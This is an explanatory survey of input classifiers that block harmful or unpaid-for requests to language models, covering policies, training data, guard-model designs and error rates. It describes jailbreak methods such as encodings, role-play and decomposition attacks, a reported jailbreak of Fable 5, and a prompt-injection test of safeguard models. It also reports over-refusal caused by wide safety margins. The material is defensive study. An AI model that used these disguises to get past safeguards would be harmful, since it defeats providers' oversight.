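# Input classifiers for blocking harmful or unauthorised requests to language models, and the problem of covering many feature combinations

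## What an input classifier is and what it is asked to decide

An input classifier, or prompt filter, is a model that reads a request before it reaches the large language model that would answer it, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, and decides whether to let it through. The classifier does not write answers itself and is usually much smaller than the language model. Input classifiers are a type of guard model, which is a separate model that judges the safety of prompts, answers or both.

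Companies use input classifiers to block two kinds of requests. The first are requests that nobody should get an answer to, such as help with building a chemical weapon. The second are requests for gated features, which are capabilities that only some customers may use, such as advanced virology or coding help reserved for customers who have paid for it.

A chat service might have three gated features: solving maths problems, writing SQL (the language for querying databases) and summarising text. Ordinary conversation is free. One customer, Ana, has bought maths and summarising. Another, Ben, has bought only SQL. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) locked these three features, plus general knowledge, to test whether a provider could sell features one by one.

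### The path of one request

When Ana pastes in a long email thread and asks for a summary, the provider's software looks up her account, and the input classifier reads the text before the main model produces anything. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open input classifier from the company Astroware AI, gives the order as prompt, guard, gating or routing, and then the language model. The guard is the classifier. It outputs a signal, and the surrounding application determines the action, which could be to let the request pass, block it, log it, ask the user what they meant, or send it to a human reviewer. Two companies can therefore run the same classifier and treat the same request differently.

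Ana's request passes the filter, and the main model receives it. The provider has trained the model to decline certain requests, so it may still refuse one that the filter let through. If it does answer, an output classifier can check the text as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic whose output classifier predicts, at every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once the prediction passes a set level. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later design with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request, and a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations.

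Sharma and colleagues measured how much the classifiers add to refusal training. They tested jailbreaks (prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards) that had not been used to train the classifiers. The main model on its own refused 14% of them, and adding input and output classifiers raised the refusal rate above 95%. The classifiers in that test targeted only chemical weapons, and the result doesn't separate the input classifier's effect from the output classifier's. In an earlier round of testing by outsiders, one participant's apparent success came from an implementation error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

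Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how input checks work in a live product, Claude Fable, a line of very capable models open to general users. The checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The block may come before any output or partway through the answer. The Claude apps then usually send the request to a less capable Claude model as a fallback and tell the user about the switch. That model has its own safety systems, which may also block the request. Attempts to extract Fable's reasoning get no fallback.

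### Harmful requests and unauthorised requests

A service can decide whether a request is harmful from its content alone, but to decide whether it is unauthorised, the service also needs the user's permissions. Suppose Ana and Ben send the same request for an SQL query that lists every customer who ordered twice in March. Ana's permission set, the gated features she may use, is {maths, summarising}, and her locked set, the ones she may not use, is {SQL}. Ben's sets are the other way round, so he gets the query and Ana doesn't. If either of them asks for code to wipe a stranger's database, the service should refuse, whatever their permissions.

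He and colleagues write the rule for gated features as a function of a feature and a client: a valid response if the client has authorisation for the feature, a refusal otherwise. That handles one feature at a time, and real requests are messier. Ana may ask for a summary of the email thread and then for the SQL that fetches the orders mentioned in it. Her request now draws on a feature combination, {summarising, SQL}. If R is the set of gated features that a request draws on and L is the user's locked set, the strict policy is to block whenever

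R ∩ L ≠ ∅,

that is, whenever the request needs at least one feature the user lacks. A softer policy would have the model write the summary and leave out the query, but a filter that can only pass or block the whole request can't do that.

R is harder to determine than L because it requires reading the text, while L can be looked up in a database. A configuration is the filter's behaviour for one locked set. He and colleagues reject prompt filtering because they think a provider would have to train classifiers for too many feature combinations.

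Ana's lock exists for commercial reasons. Other locks exist to prevent harm, and for those the line between harmful and unauthorised requests is less clear. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher could ask it, and so could someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect. The text of the question doesn't show which of them is asking. The rest of the conversation might contain clues to the user's purpose, but the user can make those up. Wybitul proposes refusing such grey-zone questions by default and answering them only for users who pass a check outside the chat: an identity check for moderate risks, and something like a biosafety certificate for high ones. The paper does not test this proposal.

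Providers have since built similar gates. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, Red Team Access is required for exploit development, and Specialized Access is required for authorised attacks on critical infrastructure. Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent, so one product does both jobs.

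Access restrictions can differ by subject as well as by level. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave a group of cyberdefenders the same underlying model, named Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned a programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cyber ones, for selected biologists. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which users verify their identity before doing high-risk security work.

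### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers first compute a score for how strongly they rate a request as one to block. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a model at Meta to begin its output with "safe" or "unsafe", and used the probability of "unsafe" as the score. The threshold is the score at which the provider starts blocking. If the SQL gate gives Ana's query 0.62, a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through.

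The filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a permitted request that it blocks, and a miss is a forbidden request that it lets through. The matching rates are:

- false positive rate = permitted requests blocked ÷ all permitted requests
- miss rate = forbidden requests let through ÷ all forbidden requests

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. For gated features, neither rate is very meaningful unless we specify whose permissions apply. For example, blocking the March query is correct for Ana but a false positive for Ben.

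Because harmful requests are so rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sampled user prompts at OpenAI and found self-harm in 0.04% of them and hateful threats in 0.017%. At that rate, a million requests would include 400 about self-harm. A filter with an illustrative false positive rate of 1% and miss rate of 10% would catch 360 of them and wrongly block about 10,000 other requests, roughly 28 for every correct block. Fractions of a percent therefore matter to providers. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on production traffic, and Anthropic's later system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The SQL gate's task is probably easier, because customers without SQL will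 ask for it often and a miss costs the company only a little revenue.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin around the forbidden area, where the classifier blocks requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it reasoned that it would otherwise have to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

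### Rewording and disguise

Ana can get inconsistent verdicts from the SQL gate without trying to cheat. One day she asks for a SQL query for the March orders, and another day she asks how to get the March orders out of the table. Both requests mean the same thing, so they should get the same verdict, and a change in verdict between them is called a label flip. Markov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that rates the sentiment of film reviews, which may score "a short and moving film" and "a short and moving movie" differently. Flips can also affect harmless requests, for example when a marketing memo uses a violent figure of speech.

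Some people deliberately disguise a forbidden request so that the classifier will pass it. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists encodings, role-play, fictional framing and claims of authority among the methods, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. A universal jailbreak is one that works for most questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build something like a weapon needs many detailed answers, all of them correct, and can't check them.

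Ordinary users choose their words without thinking about the filter, so a sample of traffic shows roughly how often innocent rewording changes the verdict. An attacker keeps trying until something works. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, and providers can ban accounts, but the average miss rate is still a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

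An attacker can also split a harmful question into mundane ones and ask those instead, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack. Because each question really is mundane, a filter that classifies each one correctly may still pass them all. This is much of Wybitul's case for restricting grey-zone requests to users with credentials.

### From keyword lists to multi-domain classifiers

The crudest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that the vocabulary of weapons, fraud and malware also appears in journalism, teaching and defensive security, so a guard that relies on keywords blocks many people doing that work too. Moderation APIs, online services that score text by category, were an improvement. The one Markov and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022 covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for three severe subcategories.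 Inan and colleagues found such tools a bad fit for chat assistants because they didn't distinguish the user's words from the assistant's, enforced a fixed policy, ran on small models and couldn't be retrained by customers. Their Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was a 7-billion-parameter language model that took the policy as part of its prompt, and their labelled dataset held only 13,997 prompts and responses. Other open guard models followed, including WildGuard and ShieldGemma in 2024 and Qwen3Guard in 2025. In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues generated training data from a constitution, a set of written rules about allowed and forbidden content. By June 2026 the classifiers on Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor), and Anthropic later extended them to cover some work on building frontier language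 models. *HaloGuard 1.0*, from July 2026, applies the constitutional method to 46 written policies, with open models as small as 0.8 billion parameters.

### Why providers use a separate filter

The 14% figure is one reason for a provider to use a filter rather than rely on refusal training alone. Another is speed, because the provider can update the filter without having to change the model. In August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier after several weeks of work. Staff rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

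A separate filter is also easier to audit. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a classifier that returns a policy category and a confidence with each verdict, so a team can find out whether the classifier's mistakes cluster in categories such as fraud or self-harm. When a team generates the training data from written rules, anyone with access to the rules can read what the filter is supposed to block, though finding out what it actually blocks requires testing.

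Input classifiers are attractive for gated features mainly because a provider can set them separately for each user. Anthropic offers approved security professionals "reduced blocking classifiers", while other users may be blocked when they attempt the same kinds of work. A separate main model for each level of access would be more robust, since the restricted knowledge would be absent from the model, but Wybitul judges this impractical because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of variants.

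Llama Guard offers a lighter way to switch a category on or off, which is to edit the list of forbidden categories in its prompt. To train the model to judge only by the categories listed, Inan and colleagues took some training examples, deleted the category that the text violated, and changed the label to "safe". Their categories were harms such as violence and criminal planning, so the method may not work as well for paid features. Applying it to them would mean listing SQL as forbidden in Ana's prompt but not in Ben's.

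The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, though Anthropic puts the increase for its later system at roughly 1%. The harder problem is that providers often keep the filter less capable than the main model so that users don't have to wait. An attacker can exploit this difference with a request that only the main model can interpret.

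## Writing the blocking policy and turning it into training data

An aim like "no dangerous biology" is too vague for labelling training examples. Two careful people could disagree about whether a question about growing a virus is dangerous. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Before training a filter, someone has to replace "dangerous" with a list of topics and tasks that a human or machine labeller can check a request against.

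### Rules for both sides of the line

The constitutions that Sharma and colleagues wrote list both forbidden and permitted tasks. For chemical weapons, the forbidden tasks include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted tasks include listing common medications, explaining the properties of household chemicals and explaining high-school chemistry. A labeller can decide whether a request asks for one of these tasks without first judging how dangerous it is. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry will probably block harmless chemistry too, and Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted tasks essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

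A policy also has to define how much help is too much. When Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for weapons-related requests in 2025, it did not intend them to block requests for single, commonly available facts. It gave the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin as an example, but said the safeguards might block that request anyway.

*HaloGuard 1.0* divides its policies much more finely, splitting its 29 harmful policies into 2,416 subcategories. Each subcategory lists the words it shares with innocent requests and the innocent uses that are easiest to mistake for it. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the innocent uses are fire investigation, forensic testing for accelerants and fire science teaching. The subcategories are this narrow because each forbidden item needs a harmless counterpart, which is hard to identify for a category as broad as violence.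 For planning an arson, the counterpart is investigating one.

Each policy also has one of four risk tiers, which determines how much legitimate use the policy permits. The permitted range is narrow for chemical and biological weapons and broad for fraud and illegal drugs. The violence policy has to allow figures of speech such as "kill it in the market", but the policies on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons make no such allowance.

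### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Even when the rules are clear, a classifier can't classify some requests with confidence. Anthropic blocks these as part of its safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin reduces misses and also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier receives an answer from the margin, which is probably harmless, rather than from the forbidden core. Anthropic classed a June 2026 incident as a jailbreak of this kind. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on June 12 after learning of their report, and Anthropic suspended access to the model until July 1.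 During the suspension, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

With a wider margin, a classifier flags more harmless requests from ordinary users. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Even before that change, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026).

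### The Fable 5 biology classifier

When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, the blocking policy covered almost all of biology. A question about a blood test was likely to go to a less capable model, just like a question about engineering a virus. Anthropic's tests had indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else, and the company was still working on a classifier that could tell the two kinds of question apart.

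For the August update, staff revised the constitution to spell out harmless uses and asked internal and external experts to comment. After retraining the classifier, they checked that it still flagged harmful requests and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. The update allowed questions about lab results and symptoms, educational questions, and more of the clinical work that healthcare professionals do.

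Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. As with Wybitul's antibody question, a request in these subjects often doesn't show who is asking, so Anthropic checks the user instead. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply for access to the advanced capabilities through a verification programme.

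Anthropic has described the 85% fall in biology fallbacks in two ways. In August, it reported the figure as the drop in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* reported it as the drop in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure would include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, while the September figure covers only mistaken ones. Neither announcement gives the change in the miss rate.

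The 85% drop reported in August doesn't show how many dual-use research requests the new classifier still catches. Suppose the launch classifier produced 1,000 biology fallbacks in a day, 900 on harmless requests and 100 on dual-use research. An 85% drop leaves 150. If the new classifier still catches all 100 research requests, it wrongly blocks 50 harmless ones. If it catches only 70, it wrongly blocks 80, and 30 requests that the policy forbids now reach Fable. Both outcomes fit the August figure, and Anthropic says only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on such content. The better outcome is plausible, because the launch policy was so broad that Anthropic could release many harmless requests without loosening its restrictions on research, but the published figures can't confirm it.

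### Sorting cyber requests

Anthropic allowed some cybersecurity requests because it wanted defenders to be able to scan their own code for vulnerabilities. In July 2026, it published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, denial of service, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
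| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would struggle to find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, malware reverse engineering | Allow, apart from occasional false positives |

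Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the possible responses as allow, monitor or block, but doesn't specify which group of requests is monitored. It is probably low-risk dual use, since Anthropic allows many of those requests and runs offline monitoring alongside the classifiers.

A capability is classed as prohibited use if it helps attackers far more than defenders. This category includes some things that defenders do regularly, such as evading detection software, because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of damage. In high-risk dual use, attackers and hired security testers perform the same actions, and the difference is who is doing the work and who authorised it.

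That difference also determines who can get an exemption. On the Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic gives vetted professionals access to high-risk dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program, but it keeps prohibited uses blocked for them too. In the terms used for Ana and Ben, high-risk dual use is a gated feature, and prohibited use is in nobody's permission set.

Some of the July rules were hard for a classifier to apply. One was that Fable 5 should find ordinary vulnerabilities but not those that other widely available models would miss. Users who ask for a code check don't know what it will find, and a classifier can't tell from the request. What the rule allowed would also change whenever a competitor released a better model. In September, Anthropic set a simpler rule for Fable 5.1, which may look for vulnerabilities but may not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration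 testing or for scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still go to a less capable model.

Anthropic attributed a 60% drop in false positives from its cyber safeguards partly to this change. Some blocks on vulnerability hunting that were correct under the July policy would have been false positives under the September one. A false positive rate can therefore fall because the company changed its policy, without the classifier classifying requests any more accurately.

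Users can't always tell what the classifiers will block. The July list classed malware reverse engineering as benign, but by October Anthropic was warning general users that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. The company may have changed the policy, or the safety margin may cover this work.

### From rules to prompts

Once the constitution exists, a language model can write the training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because an ordinary model would refuse to write many of the forbidden prompts. The model wrote queries across the constitution's categories, and a second model removed any refusals. If the policy changes, the provider can edit the constitution and generate new data without paying people to relabel the old examples.

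Prompts written by a model tend to be too tidy. Real users write fragments, slang and typos, and a classifier trained on clean text may learn the generator's style along with the policy. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the generator imitates the length, tone and vocabulary of an existing prompt, often one from a real user. It writes a forbidden prompt and a harmless one together, in the same style, so that the classifier can't use style to predict the label.

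Sharma and colleagues then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the ones they had, varying the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Each version keeps the original's label, which also trains the classifier to classify different wordings of a request the same way. They also had a model write new attacks for the training set. They found that, at a fixed false positive rate, classifiers generally caught more attacks as the amount of training data and the number of transformations grew.

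Restyling can backfire if it is applied to only the harmful or only the harmless prompts. An early design of *HaloGuard 1.0* translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The released version uses translations of both harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts, in 46 languages. It also applies role-play frames, claims of authority and encodings to both kinds of prompt.

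### Hard negatives and minimal-edit pairs

A hard negative is a harmless prompt that looks like a forbidden one. The most useful hard negatives come in minimal-edit pairs, where two prompts share nearly all their words but only one should be blocked. *HaloGuard 1.0* takes this idea from earlier work on tasks such as sentiment classification, where researchers edited documents just enough to change the correct label. Classifiers trained only on the original documents failed on the edited versions.

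Ana's SQL gate shows how such pairs place the boundary. Suppose the training data consists of small talk, labelled "allow", and this request, labelled "block":

- "Write a SQL query for the March orders report."

Any of the words "SQL", "query", "March", "orders" or "report" separates this request from the small talk, so the classifier could latch on to any of them. The developer then adds a near-copy, labelled "allow":

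- "Write a SQL joke for the March orders report."

The joke contains every word on that list except "query", so the others no longer work as shortcuts. A third prompt, also labelled "allow", deals with "query":

- "Write a reply to the query about the March orders report."

Here "query" means a customer's question. No single word now separates the blocked prompt from the allowed ones, but blocking whenever "SQL" and "query" occur together still fits all three. To rule out that shortcut, the developer could add a blocked request that needs SQL but contains neither word, and an allowed one that contains both. Each added example eliminates more of the wrong rules, until the easiest one left to learn is close to the intended rule of blocking requests that need SQL written.

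Writing pairs also exposes gaps in the policy. Ana, who has paid for summarising but not for SQL, might paste in a SQL query and ask for a summary. Nobody can label her request until the constitution specifies whether reading SQL counts as using it.

*HaloGuard 1.0* builds a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, and its software treats a missing one as an error. Each counterpart changes more than a minimal edit would. It keeps the topic and, where possible, the risky vocabulary, but takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics, and refers to real statutes, cases or agencies. A search-based check found and corrected errors in about 3% of those references.

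These pairs vary the user's apparent purpose, which users can lie about. If the two halves differed only in a claim to be a journalist, the classifier would learn to treat that claim as evidence that a request is harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* reduces this risk by keeping operational detail out of the harmless half, so the halves also differ in what they ask for. Adding claims of authority to harmful prompts also helps. The problem is much smaller for a commercial gate like Ana's, because her pairs vary whether the request needs SQL, and the reason for wanting SQL doesn't affect the verdict.

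Pairs do little to stop a classifier from blocking ordinary requests because of odd formatting or an aggressive tone. To address this, *HaloGuard 1.0* includes a separate pool of everyday prompts about programming, health, creative writing and similar subjects. Of its 1,259,451 records, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden area, and 17% are everyday prompts. The last two groups train the classifier not to block harmless requests.

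Sharma and colleagues' first prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. They then greatly expanded the harmless half of the constitution, reset the thresholds and used more kinds of restyling. With the improved method, a classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on the same service. It also let through fewer of the attacks collected from the prototype's testers, though the testers had not designed those attacks for the new system. Because the team changed several things at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from expanding the harmless half of the constitution.

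### Filtering the data

Generated training data can contain errors that no one notices. A model asked to translate a harmful prompt may refuse in the target language, and the refusal then enters the training set as if it were a user's request. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that this problem was discovered when a Swahili refusal passed a filter that looked for English phrases. The pipeline now scores how similar each translation is in meaning to 16 stock refusals. Genuine translations scored between 0.40 and 0.61 and refusals between 0.85 and 0.95, so a cut-off of 0.72 separates them well.

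Other filters work less evenly across languages. One removes translations that repeat the same text over and over, a fault that affected over 27% of one provider's Yoruba output. Another uses a language model to check that a translated harmful prompt still makes the same request. In a pilot with Amharic, that model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. The team switched this filter off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so the data in those languages goes through one fewer check.

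Harmless training prompts need filtering as well. If a fire investigator's question includes instructions for setting a fire, the classifier learns that such instructions are safe. A filter therefore rejects or rewrites harmless prompts that contain operational detail.

The developer also has to keep related examples together when dividing the data into training and test sets. *HaloGuard 1.0* assigns a prompt, its harmless counterpart and all their translations and restyled versions to the same set. If the arson prompt were in the training set and the fire investigation prompt in the test set, the classifier would be tested on a topic and vocabulary it had already seen, so its score would be weaker evidence of whether it could tell the two purposes apart.

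### Training and the two kinds of error

Training the classifier is fairly routine. Sharma and colleagues put each input into a template that describes the task and fine-tuned a language model to produce the verdict as its next token. *HaloGuard 1.0* fine-tunes open Qwen3.5 models to write a short label with the verdict and the policy category. Training took eight hours for the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 31 hours for the 4-billion-parameter model on two H100 GPUs.

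On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model had a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. Its average F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harmful prompts and false positives, was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best other open guard model tested. The paper gives conflicting figures for the larger model. One table has 4.7% false positives and 7.7% misses, and another has 3.5% and 9.6%, so it is unclear whether the extra size mainly reduces misses or false positives.

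The developers then checked 1,420 errors against their own constitution and concluded that the benchmarks were often wrong.

They classed 77% of the apparent misses as labelling mistakes, but only 3% of the false positives. One of the mislabelled misses was "Write a plan for world domination", which a benchmark had labelled harmful. With those labels corrected, the smaller model's miss rate falls to 3.1% and its false positive rate to 3.2%. Some of these corrections reflect a difference in policy, because the benchmarks' annotators followed different rules.

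The results across languages are much worse. In a separate evaluation, the smaller model wrongly blocked 22.1% of safe prompts in English, 68.5% in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages such as Thai and Vietnamese. The larger model still wrongly blocked 60.7% and 52.6% in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this partly to a shortage of harmful training examples, which make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. The paper's own figures weaken that explanation, because the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for the European group (26.7%), yet the smaller model wrongly blocked only 22.5% and 16.2% of safe prompts in those groups.

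## Choosing what the classifier reads and how it is built

The same labelled requests can train very different filters. A developer can turn each request into a list of numbers and classify that, fine-tune a language model on the full text, give a model the written policy along with the request, or use the main model's internal activations. The choice affects how much computation each check takes, how easily the provider can change the rules, and which disguised requests get past the filter.

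### A small classifier on text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, used a 33-million-parameter model to turn each request into 384 numbers, and then trained small classifiers on those numbers. The simplest was logistic regression:

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

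Here x is the embedding, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The filter blocks the request if p reaches the threshold, which is 0.25 by default.

Logistic regression caught 94.7% of harmful test prompts, and the best of the seven classifiers, which combines many small decision trees, caught 95.9%. The gap is small because the embedding already captures most of what separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Computing the embedding takes about 35 of the 38 milliseconds that logistic regression needs per request. The 37.6-millisecond latency given alongside the 95.9% in the abstract is for a different classifier and leaves out some overheads. Measured end to end, the most accurate classifier averaged 70 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% of requests took over 460 milliseconds. That average is still well below the 255 milliseconds that the paper gives for Llama Guard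 2.

The embedding is an average over all the tokens in the request, so harmless wording can dilute a harmful request. Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 prompts that hid a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure, and the filter caught none of them at the default threshold. At a threshold of 0.03 it caught all 60, and the paper reports no false positives among 2,000 harmless prompts.

The second half of that result is hard to believe. The paper reports that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, but the classifier's precision at the default threshold was 95.2%. About one in twenty of the prompts it blocked at that threshold was therefore harmless and must have scored at least 0.25. Lowering the threshold can only add to those false positives.

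The filter caught 7% of prompts in one common encoding when it read them as they were, and all of them when a preprocessing step decoded them first. Prompts in an encoding that the developer didn't anticipate would probably get through.

All the harmless prompts came from a single dataset and all the harmful ones from others, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the dataset's style. The matched pairs in *HaloGuard 1.0* are meant to prevent this. For Ana's SQL gate, an embedding classifier would need little compute and could probably separate database questions from small talk. It would have more trouble telling the SQL joke about the March orders from the real SQL request, because their embeddings are probably close.

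### Fine-tuned guard models

A fine-tuned guard model such as Llama Guard or *HaloGuard 1.0* processes the whole request as a language model does, so it can use word order and context that an averaged embedding loses. But each check requires a full pass through hundreds of millions or billions of parameters.

Its other weakness is that the policy it learns from examples is hard to change. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tested existing guard models on rules that businesses might set for their chatbots, such as a ban on offering discounts. The researchers gave each model the rules through its own mechanism for custom categories, if it had one. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 13.1, WildGuard 20.9 and NemoGuard 23.7. The same models scored between 64 and 94 on several standard safety benchmarks.

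These tests checked whether the chatbot's replies broke a rule, so they are only indirect evidence about filtering requests. But Ana's SQL lock is much more like a ban on discounts than a ban on violent content. A provider that wants to use a guard model for paid features should expect to train it on those features.

### Models that read the policy at run time

The alternative is to train a model to apply whatever policy it is given. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a policy and a piece of content, reason in writing about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. The developer changes the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends this design when harms change quickly, when there are too few examples to train a classifier, or when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier. It suits cases where a good explanation matters more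 than speed.

Putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. A guard model that has always seen violent text labelled "unsafe" may keep flagging it after the rule against violence is removed. *SingGuard* (2026) addresses this by training on the same content under different policies and relabelling it to match each one. Llama Guard's training similarly deleted categories, but *SingGuard* also edits and adds rules. For Ana and Ben, the March query would appear twice in the training data, labelled "block" when SQL is on the forbidden list and "allow" when it isn't.

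Hoover and colleagues measured the effect of training on varied policies. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models and combined those into 40,000 policies. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary safety data had an F1 of 33.3 on their test of unfamiliar policies, and the same model trained on the varied policies reached 75.4. On a standard safety benchmark, however, the policy-trained version scored 68.0 and the safety-trained version 79.6. *SafePyramid* (2026) is a stricter test of the same ability. Its policies are about entirely fictional concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

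Hoover and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3, an untuned open model, fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. When they used GPT-4o to label their training data, they gave it one rule at a time, because general-purpose models do best that way, and counted a dialogue as a violation if it broke any rule. The strict policy for gated features likewise blocks a request that needs any locked feature. A provider could therefore ask about SQL, maths and summarising separately and combine the answers, though this would take more calls to the model.

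OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy on several policies at once. The 120b model matched the correct labels for every policy on 46.3% of test inputs, the 20b model on 43.6%, and the much larger gpt-5-thinking on 43.2%. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these figures suggest, because one wrong label makes the whole input count as wrong. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right only 46% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. The SQL gate's task is also easier than this test, because a wrong label for a feature that Ana has already bought doesn't affect her.

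OpenAI acknowledges that these models are slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform them. In OpenAI's own systems, small classifiers first pick out content on a subject such as biology, and a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

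Newer designs are meant to keep the policy flexible without the long written reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard model has a fast mode that gives the verdict first. This mode had an F1 of 72.5 on unfamiliar policies, compared with 73.1 with reasoning. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compresses the reasoning into ten internal steps that the model never writes out. Its 4-billion-parameter guard averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times as fast as a reasoning model of the same size.

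*Jev-Guard* (2026) organises policies in a tree, picks the branch that applies and classifies the content under it, in 240 milliseconds on average. It chose the right branch 93.1% of the time, so it checks some content against the wrong rules. A service with gated features can skip part of the branch selection, because an account such as Ana's already shows which features are locked.

The written reasoning can help staff find out why a request was blocked, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including rules that differ from the policy supplied. *ConsisGuard* (2026) tries to prevent this during training. A teacher model receives the policy, the content and the correct verdict, and writes an explanation. The developers discard explanations that don't follow from the policy or don't support the verdict.

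A model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions in the text it is checking. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its safeguard models say "access granted" when the system message forbade it. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both less often than the general models they were built from. OpenAI considers this less important because it intends the safeguard models for internal use only. However, an input filter reads text written by outsiders, including attackers. The test presented the user's message as chat rather than as content to classify, so it may overstate the risk.

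### Linear probes

Every filter described so far is separate from the main model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises this because each check needs its own pass through a guard model, and the guard has no access to what happens inside the main model. A linear probe instead uses the activations, the numbers that the main model computes at each layer as it processes a token.

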